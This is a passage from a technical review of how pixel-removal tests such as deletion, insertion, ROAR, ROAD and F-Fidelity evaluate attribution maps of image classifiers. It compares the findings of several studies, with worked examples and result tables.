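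In one set of experiments on ImageNet pictures, the choice of replacement affected the score more than the number of regions, their shape or the network did. Diffusion models gave the highest scores. Pasting in pieces of a random training photograph gave low scores; the pasted pixels were natural, but they didn't match the rest of the picture. Simple replacements such as the mean colour did better with a few large regions, while inpainting and diffusion did better with many small ones, where they had less to fill in per region.

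Two ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways reacted very differently to patches of the mean colour. One had trained on heavily altered pictures, and it still classified a photograph correctly and with high confidence when flat patches covered most of it. Looking at an altered picture is therefore a poor way to judge how unfamiliar it is to a particular network. In a vision transformer, filling gaps with a diffusion model had nearly the same effect as dropping the tokens, and the activations inside the network were also similar. Blücher and colleagues reasonably count this in favour of diffusion, since the two procedures have little else in common.

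However, the R-OMS score is high both when the altered picture is familiar to the network and when the replacement failed to remove anything. Replacing every pixel with itself would score extremely well. The husky example shows that diffusion models can come close to this, so their high scores don't prove that they make good replacements.

Blücher and colleagues then built 40 versions of the perturbation test from five replacements, four region sizes and two networks. They used each version to rank the same few attribution methods on 100 pictures. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant regions first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. They note that someone who wants to promote a method could pick the version in which it does best.

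They propose using the difference between the two areas, LeRF minus MoRF, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. To see why this might help, suppose a harsh replacement gives a random order an average probability of only 0.1. If the most relevant regions are replaced first, even a perfect map can do at most 0.1 better than random, so good and bad maps get similar scores. If the least relevant regions are replaced first, a map can do up to 0.9 better. With a gentle replacement and a random average of 0.8, these limits become 0.8 and 0.2. The two limits add up to 1 for any replacement, so the difference always has the same range.

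On the same 40 versions, the symmetric relevance gain produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring and low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the result across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the most-relevant-first test and 0.0128 for the least-relevant-first test. This agreement between versions is useful, but they could agree on a wrong ranking.

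The linear formula suggests that a map should do best when its method uses the same replacement as the test. Blücher and colleagues found this with Shapley values, although the effect was fairly small. In a test that used inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 when calculated with inpainting and 0.40 when calculated with the mean colour. Relevance propagation, the best of the backward-pass methods, scored 0.35, so a shared replacement doesn't explain the whole ranking.

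### A replacement image made by feature visualisation

Picard and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with eleven replacements, mostly on ResNet50 and ImageNet. Besides black, noise and various averages, they shuffled pixels within the picture and scrambled its spatial frequencies, the waves of light and dark that add up to an image. They measured the two demands separately:

- Information removal: they recorded how far the class scores, taken as logits, fell as the replacement spread over the picture.
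- Unfamiliarity: they compared the network's internal activations for the altered picture with those for the training pictures, and took the distance to the nearest one.

None of the eleven replacements did well on both measures. The more information a replacement removed, the further it took the picture from the training data. The replacements weren't neutral either. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 pictures made only of replacement pixels, it classified most of them with high confidence.

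In a comparison of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, the deletion ranking changed a great deal with the choice of replacement pixels. The changes are shown in charts without a rank correlation, so their exact size is hard to judge. Insertion, tested on 14,000 explanations, gave much more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from pictures far from the training data. Because insertion starts with such pictures, a map can score well just by bringing the network back to pictures like its training data in a few steps. About 80% of the deletion score came from pictures fairly close to the training data. Deletion was as unstable on a vision transformer as on ResNet50, and insertion was less stable on the transformer.

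With ten replacements and twelve attribution methods, the symmetric relevance gain gave a ranking about as unstable as deletion or insertion alone. Picard and colleagues attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' earlier result to that study's lack of replacements that remove a lot of information. The number of methods may also matter, since with twelve methods instead of the earlier study's six, more of them can have nearly equal scores and swap places.

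Picard and colleagues conclude that a good replacement should depend on the model but not on the picture. To make one, they turn activity maximisation around. They search for an image x that brings the activations in the last layer before the class scores as close to zero as possible:

minimise ‖f_ℓ(x)‖²

Here f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in that layer, and the expression is the sum of their squares. If all the activations are zero, the class scores depend only on the constants b_j in the final layer. The search uses an image prior that fixes the strength of every spatial frequency at its dataset average, and adjusts only the positions of the waves. The tester then fills each gap with the pixels at the same place in the resulting image. These images looked very different across the nine networks tested.

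In their measurements, this image removed information more effectively than the existing replacements while keeping the pictures closer to the training data. However, the measures are biased towards it, because zero activations in that layer remove all the evidence behind the class scores by construction, and also keep the distance to the training data small. As Picard and colleagues themselves note, an image with zero activations can't be further from the nearest training picture than the size of the smallest set of training activations. A small distance therefore doesn't show that the image resembles a photograph.

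Zero may not be neutral either. The two-pixel classifier still gives a score of 5 when both inputs are zero, because a dark *a* raises the score. The absence of a feature can likewise raise a network's score for a class. The argument also covers only the complete image, while the test inserts fragments of it into a photograph, where they may not be neutral. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop before it finds the best image. They also don't show that the new image produces more accurate rankings, which would require testing it on networks known to rely on particular features.

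### Adversarial changes instead of overwriting

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid overwriting pixels by starting with an adversarial attack, which changes a picture very slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. The attack raises or lowers every colour value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, using the gradient to choose the direction that should lower the probability of the correct class. They then undo the changes pixel by pixel, starting with those the attribution map ranks as most relevant, and plot how quickly that probability recovers. A larger area under the curve indicates a better map. They can leave out pictures on which the attack fails.

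They compared this test with deletion and insertion on three datasets and five convolutional networks, which makes 15 combinations. Two of the 16 maps, a random map and the output of an edge detector, were controls that ignore the network. The adversarial test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Insertion from a blurred picture put each control in that position in 12 combinations, while deletion put the random map last in only 2 and the edge detector second to last in only 3. The adversarial test's rankings were also the most similar across combinations, but only slightly, with an average rank correlation of 0.466 compared with 0.432 for blurred insertion.

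Nieradzik and colleagues argue that their altered pictures remain familiar to the network because each change is about the size of a slight brightness adjustment, which networks often encounter in training. But they choose the direction of each change to mislead the network, and they succeeded on 95.8% of the chest X-rays. Ordinary brightness adjustments don't have that effect, so a picture can have nearly the same pixel values as a training image and still be unlike anything the network has learned to handle.

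A more basic objection is that changing a pixel by 1 part in 255 removes nothing. The test measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, and so does the gradient. In a linear classifier, shifting pixel i by a small amount ε in the harmful direction lowers the output by ε|w_i|, so ranking pixels by the size of their gradient is the best possible order for every picture. SmoothGrad and plain gradients got the highest average scores on this test, 0.562 and 0.544. Under blurred insertion, plain gradients came last of the 14 real attribution methods. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map currently available, but it could also lead because it computes something similar to what the test measures.

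Sensitivity and removal can rank pixels in opposite orders. For f = 5a + 3b at a = 0.1 and b = 1, a tiny change in a affects f more than the same change in b, but overwriting a with black (0) lowers f by 0.5, while overwriting b lowers it by 3.

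## Retraining and other corrections for unfamiliar inputs

Whatever value replaces the original pixels, the altered pictures differ from the classifier's training data. One can also train a classifier on the altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a procedure they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

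1. Train a classifier on the original pictures and compute an attribution map for every picture, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In every picture, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training pictures, starting from random weights.
4. Record the new classifier's accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the map.
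5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

They used the ResNet-50 network and three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels and trained five classifiers for each setting, because results vary slightly between training runs. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Together the two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 classifiers.

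When a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture were replaced, retrained classifiers still got 63.53% of the pictures right, compared with 76.68% for intact pictures. Without retraining, accuracy on these pictures fell to 0.5%. Most of the information needed for classification was evidently still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

These are the accuracies after retraining on ImageNet pictures without their top-ranked 90% of pixels:

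| Ranking | Accuracy (%; lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Guided backpropagation, plain gradients and integrated gradients all did worse than random order at this level on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps. In the table, both use plain gradients as the underlying map.

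The sign of the attributions explains part of the poor results. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels with strongly negative attributions came last. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. But squaring alone doesn't come close to explaining the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

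### What the retrained classifier relies on

ROAR uses the original classifier only to produce the attribution maps. It then measures the accuracy of retrained classifiers, which may rely on different features. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, object that ROAR measures how much information was removed from the data, which generally differs from how much the original model relied on. They suspect this is why ROAR ranks integrated gradients below a random ordering, while several other evaluations rank it above.

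Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If it doesn't, either the pixels didn't help the classifier or the picture contains the same information elsewhere. If the information is repeated, accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed, so they test at several levels of removal.

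Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway. With retraining, it didn't fall until those twelve features, 75% of the total, were gone. They conclude that only ROAR revealed that the ranking was bad.

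Their formula for the data allows a less favourable reading. All 16 features share the same random disturbance, which is roughly ten times as large as the signal. A feature with no signal can therefore still be useful, because the model can subtract it from another feature to cancel the disturbance. A smaller case with three features shows the consequence:

x₁ = 2z + η

x₂ = z + η

x₃ = η

Here η is the shared disturbance and the label is the sign of z. If each feature also has its own tiny disturbance, least squares gives a model proportional to f = x₁ − x₃, which is about 2z. The feature x₃ alone carries no information about the label, but f relies on it. For z = 1 and η = −5, the features are −3, −4 and −5, and f is 2, which has the correct sign. If x₃ is set to 0, f becomes −3 and the prediction is wrong. A new model trained without x₃ can compute x₁ − x₂ = z and recover the label, so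 x₃ would appear worthless under ROAR.

The quick fall without retraining in the 16-feature test therefore probably reflects real reliance, at least in part. The fitted model did use many of the top-ranked features, even though the ranking was a poor guide to where the label information was.

Hooker and colleagues advise masking any inputs that the original model is known to ignore before retraining. In the three-feature case, f ignores x₂, so masking x₂ would leave the new model with only x₁, and its accuracy would fall as it should. But a deep network rarely ignores a pixel completely, and Hooker and colleagues don't apply the correction to deep networks.

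### Holes that reveal the class

Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of Food-101 images with ordinary SmoothGrad, then retrained classifiers on images that kept only 10% of their pixels. Accuracy was 83.30% with the highest-ranked pixels and 83.14% with the lowest-ranked, compared with about 68% for a random 10% and 84.54% for intact images. It would be surprising if the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels both contained nearly everything needed to recognise a dish.

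A retrained classifier may get the answer from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR covers it with a flat patch. The retrained classifier can then use the position of the patch to determine which side the object was on. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

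Rong and colleagues analyse this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much one learns about B by seeing A. A vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Let C be the class, M the mask (the list of removed positions) and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information the altered picture contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can become. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add given the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add given the altered picture.

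If every removed pixel gets the same fixed colour, one can usually recover the mask from the altered picture, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels may add 0 bits, but the mask contains 1 bit, enough to identify the class, so the test registers 1 bit when it should register 0.

To measure the effect on real pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10 without any pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Leakage this large would explain the strange Food-101 result, though nobody seems to have run the masks-only experiment on those maps.

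### Filling the holes so that they are hard to see

Rong and colleagues then looked for a way to replace missing pixels that hides the mask. Their method, noisy linear interpolation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method finds their values together by solving a system of equations. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising filled-in pixels as exact averages. A small network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour, but many more after interpolation.

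Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlation between the results. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
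| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) interpolates the removed pixels and tests the original classifier. It omits retraining because retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods once the pixels were interpolated. ROAD took 33.3 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR, and it avoids the objection that ROAR tests the wrong model.

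Interpolated pictures are still unlike those the original classifier was trained on. When Rong and colleagues removed the half of the pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients and filled them in by interpolation, a retrained classifier reached 67.5% accuracy and the original one 45.6%. Filling the pixels with a fixed colour instead gave 75.0% and 14.7%. Interpolation reduced the gap from about 60 points to about 22, which was enough to preserve most of the ranking on this dataset but not the accuracies.

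On Food-101, the rankings with and without retraining also agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 for both removal orders. But without retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders fell from 0.32 with a fixed colour to −0.03 with interpolation. Rong and colleagues point out that the accuracy curves were so close that small differences could change the ranking. They also doubt that the two orders should agree perfectly. This seems right, because one order tests dependence and the other sufficiency, but it makes the higher agreement on CIFAR-10 a less convincing sign that ROAD ranks maps correctly.

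### Blurred maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two controls that ignore the classifier. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area, placed at random. These were the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share of the picture removed | Random pixels (%) | One random rectangle (%) |
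|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the scattered control, although neither contains any information about a classifier. Without retraining, scattered holes seemed to do more damage than compact ones. Retraining apparently reverses this, presumably because a new classifier can learn to fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but can't recover a bird that is missing altogether.

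Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in ROAR, appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture. These two methods may have done better partly because of the shape of the regions they removed.

Song and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, based on the data processing inequality. This theorem of information theory states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Let A be an attribution map of a picture X, and let k(A) be the same map after blurring. Z stands for everything about the model that the map might reveal, including the trained function and the attribution method. Then

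I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

provided that the blurring uses nothing except the map. If a blurred map gets a better ROAR score, the improvement can't come from added information about the model.

They prove with a two-pixel example that such an improvement is possible. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. A separate coin toss, Z, determines which pixel the map ranks first, so the map's scores are either (2, 1) or (1, 2). ROAR sets the top-ranked pixel to 0, which removes the information about the label only if that pixel is the first one. The best retrained classifier is then right 75% of the time.

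If we replace both scores with their sum, 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second, the new map always ranks the first pixel first, whatever Z is, so it contains no information about Z. ROAR then removes the label every time and accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as a better score. If Z stands for the pixel that a model relies on, a faithful map of a model that relies on the second pixel gets a bad score because ROAR leaves the label in the data. This is a simple example of the earlier objection about the wrong model.

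Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map, including controls, on three datasets and at three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the highest one nearby improved the scores in 74 and 76, respectively. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. Smoother maps tended to score better even before blurring. A simple measure of smoothness, the total variation between neighbouring values, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

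Blurred maps may deserve their better scores even though the inequality holds. Reversing a map's ranking, so that the most important pixel comes last, loses no information because the reversal can be undone. Undoing it makes the map a far better explanation without adding information. Blurring may likewise average out noise and leave a ranking that describes the model better, even if some information is lost. The comparison of random pixels with a random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, since neither control contains anything for a blur to bring out. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation together with the ROAR scores, which at least lets readers see whether the methods are ranked mostly by smoothness.

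### Training on pictures with missing pixels

Brocki and Chung also retrain, but only once and without using any attribution map. In feature perturbation augmentation, they train a classifier partly on images with random holes, then explain and test the same classifier. For ImageNet and Food-101, they altered half of the training batches by setting up to 30% of individual pixels to zero and adding blank squares up to 10 pixels wide. Because the holes are placed at random, their positions contain no information about the class.

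The resulting classifiers were slightly less accurate, scoring 74.7% instead of 76.2% on ImageNet and 81.5% instead of 83.5% on Food-101. They were also much less sensitive to missing pixels. When Brocki and Chung removed the pixels with the most negative attributions first, the class score rose, as it should, whereas in an ordinary classifier it fell immediately.

Each map's score was the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. On Food-101, signed integrated gradients scored 11.6 with ordinary training and 67.7 with the augmentation, while SmoothGrad-Squared stayed at about 31. The result with augmentation reverses the ranking from ROAR, which placed integrated gradients below random order and SmoothGrad-Squared among the two best methods.

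However, the signed methods may have had an advantage. They multiply the gradient by the pixel value, and the test replaced pixels with zero. This combination favours them, at least in a linear model.

The augmentation doesn't help explain a classifier that is already in use, because the newly trained classifier may rely on different features. Brocki and Chung also expect the augmentation to protect only against random holes. Holes chosen using an attribution map depend on the classifier's gradients, so they can still act like an adversarial attack.

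In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) copy an existing classifier and train the copy further on pictures with up to 10% of the pixels missing at random. To test a map, they remove a random half of its top-ranked pixels, but never more than 10% of the picture. They do this 50 times per picture and average the fall in accuracy. In a picture with 1,000 pixels, for example, they would remove 50 of the top 100 pixels, but only 100 of the top 500 because of the limit.

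The extra training made a large difference to ResNet on CIFAR-100. With 10% of the pixels missing at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the copy's fell only from 73.10% to 72.97%.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took a map and replaced more and more of it with noise. A good test should rank the resulting maps by the amount of noise. The table shows how closely the rankings matched that order when the most relevant pixels were removed, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact reverse (Zheng and colleagues use the opposite sign):

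| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal, original classifier | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisy Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Leakage might explain this, because a clean Grad-CAM mask has a recognisable shape that noise destroys. A preference for smooth maps can't be the cause, since the noisiest maps ranked best. In two of the three cases, removing only part of the top-ranked pixels was enough for a perfect ranking, and the extra training added nothing. The extra training mattered for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where even F-Fidelity made mistakes.

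Telling a map from a noisier version of itself is also easier than telling which of two different methods describes the classifier better, and the experiment doesn't test the harder task. The test pictures may be less familiar to the copy than the 10% limit suggests. During training the holes are spread over the whole picture, but in the test they can be concentrated on one object and may remove half of its pixels.

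F-Fidelity still tests a copy of the classifier rather than the original. Zheng and colleagues found that the more pixels they removed during the extra training, the less often the copy's predictions agreed with the original's. A low limit on pixel removal keeps the predictions closer but restricts what the test can find. If two cats each fill a fifth of a picture, for example, the test can never remove both, so it may miss how much the "cat" score depends on them.

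## How far versions of the test agree, and what happens when maps are optimised for it

The perturbation test has dozens of versions, which differ in replacement values, removal order and whether the model is retrained. Without correct maps to compare against, a tester can't check directly whether a version measures what it should, but can check whether its results are consistent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its checks from psychological testing, which has the same difficulty. A test has to be consistent to be right, but consistency isn't enough, since a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is also consistent.

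### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose one version of the test ranks four attribution methods in the order A, B, C, D, and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A and B each move by one place, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

One can also ask whether a single version ranks the methods alike from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues use Krippendorff's α for this:

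α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the pictures' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For example, suppose there are only two methods, A and B, and A beats B on a share p of a very large number of pictures. The rankings from two random pictures then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance, so α = (2p − 1)². If A wins on 90% of the pictures, α is 0.64. If it wins on 55%, α is only 0.01.

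If method A wins on 55% of 10,000 pictures, its lead over method B is far too large to be luck. The test can therefore show reliably that A wins more often than B but be almost useless for predicting which method's map will win on the next picture. This may not matter to someone choosing a method for general use, but it should matter to a clinician looking at a single scan.

### One network and 10,000 pictures

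Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test pictures. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value), SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of relevance propagation that gives no negative scores). An edge detector, which ignores the network, served as a control. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, replacing them with the mean colour or random colours. They also ran a simpler test that removes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in output with the map's scores.

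These are the values of α for the four real methods:

| Test | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often regard α values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which raised agreement because it usually ranked near the bottom. Removing more pixels also increased agreement. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour, α for the four methods rose from 0.19 at 20 pixels to 0.37 at 100.

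I am a little less pessimistic about these numbers than Tomsett and colleagues are. With two methods, an α of 0.37 would mean that the better one ranks first on about 80% of the pictures. Some of the disagreement may also be real, because a method can describe the network well on one picture and badly on another. α can't distinguish this from noise in the test.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores that each method's maps received under different versions of the test. Between the two removal orders, the correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They used AOPC for both orders, and a good map has a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels go first and a low one when the least relevant go first. If these are correlations of the raw scores, a positive value means that maps that do well with one order tend to do badly with the other. A likely cause is that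 some pictures lose their class score easily whichever pixels one removes.

### Why the two removal orders favour different methods

When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking was the same for both types of replacement, but nearly reversed from before. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

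Part of the reason may be that the two tests look at different pixels. If each stops after 10% of the picture, one checks only the top of the ranking and the other only the bottom. The earlier four-pixel classifier, f = 5a + 3b + c + 0d, shows what can happen when the tester removes a single pixel:

| Map's order | Fall when the top pixel goes | Fall when the bottom pixel goes |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, c, b | 5 | 3 |
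| b, a, c, d | 3 | 0 |

The first map scores better if the test perturbs the most relevant pixel first, because 5 is more than 3. The second scores better if the test perturbs the least relevant pixel first, because the pixel that map ranks lowest is useless. Neither redundancy nor distribution shift contributes to this disagreement.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two further causes. First, maps that resemble an edge detector's give low scores to large areas of even colour. Painting these areas in the mean colour removes little that the network needs, so the maps do well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. Second, painting over the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves an edge, so the same maps do badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did improve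 with them.

The other cause is negative scores. SHAP and gradient times input give some pixels negative scores, and the least-relevant-first test removes those pixels first. The output should then rise, but both methods did worse than random order. The network gave 59% of the pictures a probability above 0.99, so the output could hardly rise, while the holes left by removed pixels can lower it a lot. On the 1,600 pictures with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random order. Recording the raw class score instead of the probability would remove this upper limit.

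The random-order control, averaged over 100 random orders for each picture, exposed the problem with negative scores. But in the least-relevant-first test, the edge detector beat random order and every real method, although its maps would be the same for any network. Beating random order therefore doesn't show that a ranking describes the network, as was also the case with the centre blob that Danese and colleagues used.

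### More networks and datasets

Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results from one network show only that such tests *can* be unreliable. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used 256 correctly classified pictures from each and replaced pixels with mean, random or blurred values. They limited deletion to 15% of the pixels to reduce distribution shift. They too found that different tests seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. Methods with a strong theoretical basis that need a lot of computation, such as DeepSHAP, didn't always beat methods that need less, such as DeepLIFT. They advise rerunning the comparison for each application.

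They also included Sensitivity-n, a test that removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Unlike deletion, it uses the sizes of the scores and covers the whole map. For large pictures, though, a hundred random sets are a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Removing sets of whole segments instead of pixels gave a clearer signal.

The widest comparison of the three comes from Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, dishes, ImageNet and scenes). Not every network was paired with every dataset, but the two removal orders gave 26 rankings in all. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong:

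| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

With eight methods, this threshold is fairly strict. Two rankings still meet it if one method drops from first to fourth and the others keep their order (ρ = 0.86), but not if that method drops to fifth (ρ = 0.76). Some of the pairs that missed the threshold were moderately correlated, with ρ between 0.6 and 0.8.

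Noise probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. When Duan and colleagues ranked the methods at several stages of one network's training, the rankings hardly changed from epoch 100 to epoch 200. The disagreements therefore probably come from something systematic about the networks, the data or the removal order. That needn't be a fault in the test, since a method may suit one network better than another. But when the two removal orders give different rankings for the same network, dataset and pictures, they can both be right only if they measure different things.

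Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, which fills the gaps by interpolation, on four of the 26 cases and again found no strong correlations. This was a hard test for ROAD because four of the six pairs of cases differed in both network and dataset. Rong and colleagues had designed ROAD to make results agree across removal orders, not across networks.

As a remedy, Duan and colleagues pool the rankings. For every pair of methods, they calculate the share P of the 26 cases in which one beats the other, convert it into log(P/(1 − P)), and fit one score per method to the results. Gradient times input came first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07, a gap equivalent to the first beating the second about 56% of the time. Plain gradients came fourth, relevance propagation fifth and deconvolution last. Samek and colleagues found a different order for these three methods in 2015, with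 relevance propagation first.

Duan and colleagues expect that pooling a wide range of cases will neutralise the bias from missing pixels. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, but if removing pixels in a certain way causes the same error in every network, that error will remain in the average. All six networks were convolutional, the type that Jain and colleagues found more prone to this bias.

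### Training a network to win the test

If researchers rank methods by deletion and insertion scores, an obvious next step is to search for the map that scores best. This is difficult to do with gradients because both scores depend only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. A tiny change in a pixel's attribution value usually leaves that order unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when the order does change, the score jumps.

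In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps whose top k pixels preserve the classifier's probability. The insertion area is an average over k, the number of top-ranked pixels in the picture, so a random k gives a correct estimate on average. They therefore draw new values of k for every picture, and they get a usable gradient by adding random noise to the ranking and using a smooth approximation of the cut-off at k.

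They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the highest average of the methods tested on all four classifiers, at 0.494. The runner-up, at 0.423, was NEMt, an earlier method that also trains a network to produce maps. Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with almost 13 for RISE. But on VGG16 it came only fifth of nine. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts a map in one go, whereas most of the other methods examine the classifier's output for each new picture.

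*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network on deletion and insertion together. It replaces the sorted order with a soft one, in which a region can be partly in the top k. The method, AHA, can also take a few extra optimisation steps on the picture it is explaining.

With the transformer ViT-B/16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. TIS, a method that feeds the transformer different subsets of its tokens, had 0.142 and 0.638, so it was slightly worse on deletion but better overall. With three extra steps per picture, AHA reached 0.121 and 0.649, better than TIS on both measures.

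### A definition or a proxy

If the score is taken as the definition of faithfulness, a ranking only has to order the pixels so that removing them makes the output fall quickly and restoring them makes it rise quickly. It doesn't matter if someone found that ranking by optimisation. Møller and colleagues argue along these lines that if this kind of faithfulness is desirable, optimising it directly is the principled thing to do.

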